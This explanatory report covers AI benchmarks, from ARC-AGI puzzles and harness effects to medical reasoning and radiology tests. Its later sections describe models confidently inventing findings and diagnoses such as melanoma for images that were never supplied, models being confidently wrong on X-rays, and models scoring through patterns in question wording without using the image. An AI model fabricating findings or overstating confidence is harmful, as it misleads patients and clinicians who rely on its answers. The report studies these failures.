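Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* introduced a kind of test called an ARC puzzle. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. For instance, the first grid might contain several scattered shapes, and the second only the largest of them, coloured red. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle and rely on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowing many facts helps little.

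ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, often combines several rules in one puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these tests, reported 3.0% for leading models in May 2025 and verified a score of 92.5% in July 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on a competition in which the top score was 24%, calls refinement loops the defining theme of that year's work. In these loops, a program proposes a solution, gets feedback and revises it. The example pairs can supply this feedback because a correct rule must reproduce all of them, but a patient's scan provides no such check on a proposed diagnosis.

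ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with simple turn-based games, all of which people can solve. The games have no instructions, so the player has to discover by experiment what each action does and what the goal is. The benchmark measures whether the player succeeds and how many actions the player takes.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compares these two models' moves with their written reasoning and identifies three common failures. The models noticed what an action did but did not turn it into a general rule, mistook a new game for one from their training data, and sometimes completed a level without learning how the game worked.

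In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that controls what a model receives and what it can keep between turns. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condensed long conversations.

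Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. In the other harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Most of its failures in the standard harness therefore probably resulted from lost information rather than an inability to work out the rules.

Commentators disagree about whether the higher score is fair. When discussing its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had objected that the ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost what it had learned about a game. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers but rejects any harness built for the benchmark. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for declaring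 the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the 99.9% score.

### What the puzzle scores imply

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted by OpenAI, calls Astra's result "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". In the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra at its highest setting needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is direct evidence of efficient learning in Chollet's sense, so the near-zero scores from earlier in 2026 are a poor guide to what current models can do. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most real-world problems.

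A high score could also come from a rule other than the intended one. Astra's notes suggest that it usually found something close to the real rules. It used a compact code to record objects, controls and what each control did. When Astra could also run programs, it wrote one during a maze game to compare its predictions with what happened. The notes and the program are better evidence than the score alone, although ARC Prize shows only selected notes and cannot see the hidden reasoning behind the 99.9%.

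A player in ARC-AGI-3 can test an idea by acting on it, and a wrong idea soon leads to a wrong prediction. The closest medical equivalent is a consultation in which the model has to ask for the history and test results it needs. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested models in this kind of consultation and found that none scored above 68%. The paper suggests that larger models alone are unlikely to remove this limit. However, newer models did better, with a correlation of 0.51 between release date and performance, so 68% may not be a lasting limit.

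### Medical questions with a changed answer

A model that has learned the usual answer to a medical question may still give that answer when a detail makes it wrong. To test for this, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, started with 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions. They replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. In March and April 2025, they tested six models on both versions of these 68 questions.

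| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned its way to the original answer would also get the altered question right, because the medical facts have not changed. Suppose the correct answer was "Reassurance", and a model gave it a probability of 40% and the other three options 30%, 20% and 10%. When "None of the other answers" replaces "Reassurance", it should get the same 40% and be the best choice.

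But removing the correct option also removes a hint. A candidate might recognise reassurance as the right answer when it is listed but not think of it when it isn't, and so choose the best remaining option. No doctors took the altered test, so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to language models. The two models designed to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so we can't infer from their scores how a model from 2026 would do.

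In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) compared models with doctors on 100 questions they wrote, in which a familiar clue points to the wrong answer. In one, the patient takes a blood thinner, which would usually raise the suspicion of bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. In another, about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 produced the false claim that a special cuff could measure blood pressure on the forehead.

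Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions. The best models scored 52% (DeepSeek-R1), 50% (DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 48% (o1). Kim and colleagues designed the questions to defeat language models, so these scores are not estimates of how often the models would fail on ordinary patients.

The physicians and DeepSeek-R1 had trouble with different questions. The physicians averaged 36% on the 20 questions that most of them got wrong and 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on those same 20, almost the same as its overall score. A physician and a model like this might therefore catch some of each other's mistakes, but the study did not test them together.

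*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, changes the evidence instead of the answer options. It contains 5,383 pairs of written cases covering 49 diseases. The two cases in a pair share most of their details, but the second replaces the evidence that separates two similar diseases, so the correct diagnosis changes. The "bias trap rate" is the share of pairs in which a model repeats its first diagnosis for the second case, counting only pairs whose first case it diagnosed correctly. For example, a model that correctly diagnoses 80 first cases and repeats its diagnosis in 20 of those pairs has a rate of 25%.

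Chen and colleagues tested 17 models and report that even leading ones had high error rates. In over 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning did not mention the decisive evidence. In other errors, it mentioned the evidence but analysed it too little or explained it away. A language model wrote the altered cases, which could have introduced mistakes, but four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and several newer models have since replaced it.

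### Difficult images and radiologists

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) compared general-purpose models with radiologists on 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRIs. Each model and radiologist had to name the single most specific diagnosis from the image, with half a point for a partly correct answer. The images came from radiologists at several institutions, and a reverse image search found no copies in public datasets. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer model on the same cases.

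| Reader | Date of model test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four board-certified radiologists | | 83% |
| Four radiology trainees | | 45% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| o3 | August 2025 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, web version | November 2025 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, average of three runs through its API | November 2025 | 57% |

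The best model score nearly doubled in about three months. In one case, GPT-5 did not find the appendix and diagnosed a small bowel blockage, whereas Gemini 3.0 Pro found a swollen appendix and correctly diagnosed appendicitis. With only 50 cases, small differences in score mean little. The web version led the trainees by 3 points out of 50, which is less than the 4-point variation among the three API runs.

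The test was also somewhat favourable to radiologists. Two radiologists chose the cases, including only kinds that both had encountered within the past five years. They left out cases with many possible diagnoses and those that needed other tests. The cases are hard, but an experienced radiologist may well have seen similar ones.

A second version, RadLE 2.0, tests whether a model can tell when to leave a diagnosis to a doctor. It had 200 cases, and its results were public by July 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each reader rates its confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

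The maximum score is 2,000, or 10 points for each of the 200 cases. Suppose two models each answer 120 cases correctly with full confidence. The first answers the other 80 incorrectly with full confidence, so it scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. The second responds "I don't know" to those 80 and scores 1,200. Their accuracy is the same, but the second is much safer to use.

The radiologists scored 988.7, and the highest-scoring of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists' accuracy, so much of the gap in scores seems to come from judging when to answer. Open-weight models and models built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

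AI systems have compared more favourably with doctors in text-based consultations. The Decoder also reports that MIRA, a system for electronic health records, and AMIE both kept pace with general practitioners in simulated consultations. Those systems could rely on written or spoken information, so their results don't show whether a model can recognise a rare disease in an image.

### Questions without their images

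A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six widely used benchmarks, three of them medical, after removing the images without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy, and more on the medical benchmarks than on the general ones.

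Like the Med-MAT scores, these percentages include lucky guesses. If a model's score on four-option questions falls from 60% with images to 45% without them, it keeps 75% of its accuracy but only 20 of its 35 points above chance, or 57%. Some of the accuracy without images is also legitimate, because many medical questions describe the patient's age and symptoms, which a doctor would use too.

Models can also use clues that have nothing to do with the patient. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image models tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had evidently learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written, which would not help diagnose a real patient. In *Polish Medical Visual Question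 Answering* (2026), models did better than chance when given only the answer options, without the question or the image.

A benchmark can largely prevent models from answering its questions without the images. When *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) removed the CT and MRI images from its questions, accuracy fell close to chance, including for GPT-5. The remaining accuracy came mostly from cautious guessing. MedGemma-4B, for example, almost always chose "no pathology seen", which is correct only for normal scans.

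Testing models on new questions can also reduce how much they benefit from familiar patterns. Mercor, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, wrote 200 questions in the style of MedXpertQA-MM, one of the benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues used. It tested models from 2026, and all of them scored lower on the new questions.

| Model | Public questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
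| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.5% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.7% | 60.8% |

The new questions may be harder, which would lower every score. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest score on the public questions and the largest drop, nearly 21 points compared with 12 for GPT-5.4. Greater familiarity with the public questions could explain the larger drop, but with only 200 new questions, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points.

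### Do the models use the images they receive?

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. Comparing its average scores with and without images can hide this. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly either way, 20% only with the image and 10% only without it. The images raise its accuracy by just 10 points, but they change whether it is right on 30% of the questions. *JMed48k* (2026) counts these outcomes separately for 2,579 image questions from Japanese licensing exams.

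*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a more direct test, which covers the part of an X-ray where a finding is marked. A correct answer that depended on that part should then change. Among the general models that used the image at all, between 21% and 28% of correct answers changed on X-rays that showed the finding. These rates fell between those of two radiologists who took the same test, though the radiologists' rates differed by a factor of almost three. The covered areas were also imprecise. One radiologist judged that only 58 of 120 marked boxes covered the finding's main location, and the other judged that only 47 did.

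Both radiologists were more accurate than every model on a balanced set of X-rays with and without the findings. The balance matters because a model that always answers "yes" would get a perfect score if every finding were present.

A doctor could not use high confidence to tell which of the models' answers came from the X-ray. When the marked area of the image was covered, some correct answers changed and others stayed the same. On average, the models were more confident in the ones that stayed the same.

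### Confident answers about missing images

The most extreme unfamiliar input is a missing image, for instance after a failed upload. Asadi and colleagues asked models questions in 20 subject areas about images that had not been supplied. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants described the missing images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark testing, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

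The invented findings were often serious. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. It gave many diagnoses of heart attack, melanoma and other cancers, and overall it reported disease more often than it reported normal results or refused to answer. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

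GPT-5.1 was less accurate when Asadi and colleagues told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when it answered as though it had one. They suggest that an instruction to guess makes the model more conservative. If so, a test that asks models to guess will underestimate how many questions they can answer without images.

Offering a way to abstain helps only some models. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested open models on questions about mammograms, including how suspicious the image looked, with "none of the above" as an option. When the image was blank, missing or unrelated, InternVL and Qwen chose this option 75% to 100% of the time on the suspicion question. Lingshu chose it only when the image was an unrelated photograph, and MedGemma never chose it for an invalid image on that question.

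Confidence differed greatly between models even when they abstained correctly. Qwen's confidence was close to 100 whenever it chose "none of the above", while InternVL's was close to zero when the image was missing. A hospital that acted only on high-confidence answers would accept Qwen's abstentions and ignore InternVL's. To avoid relying on either model to abstain, the hospital could use separate software to check for a valid mammogram before sending the question.
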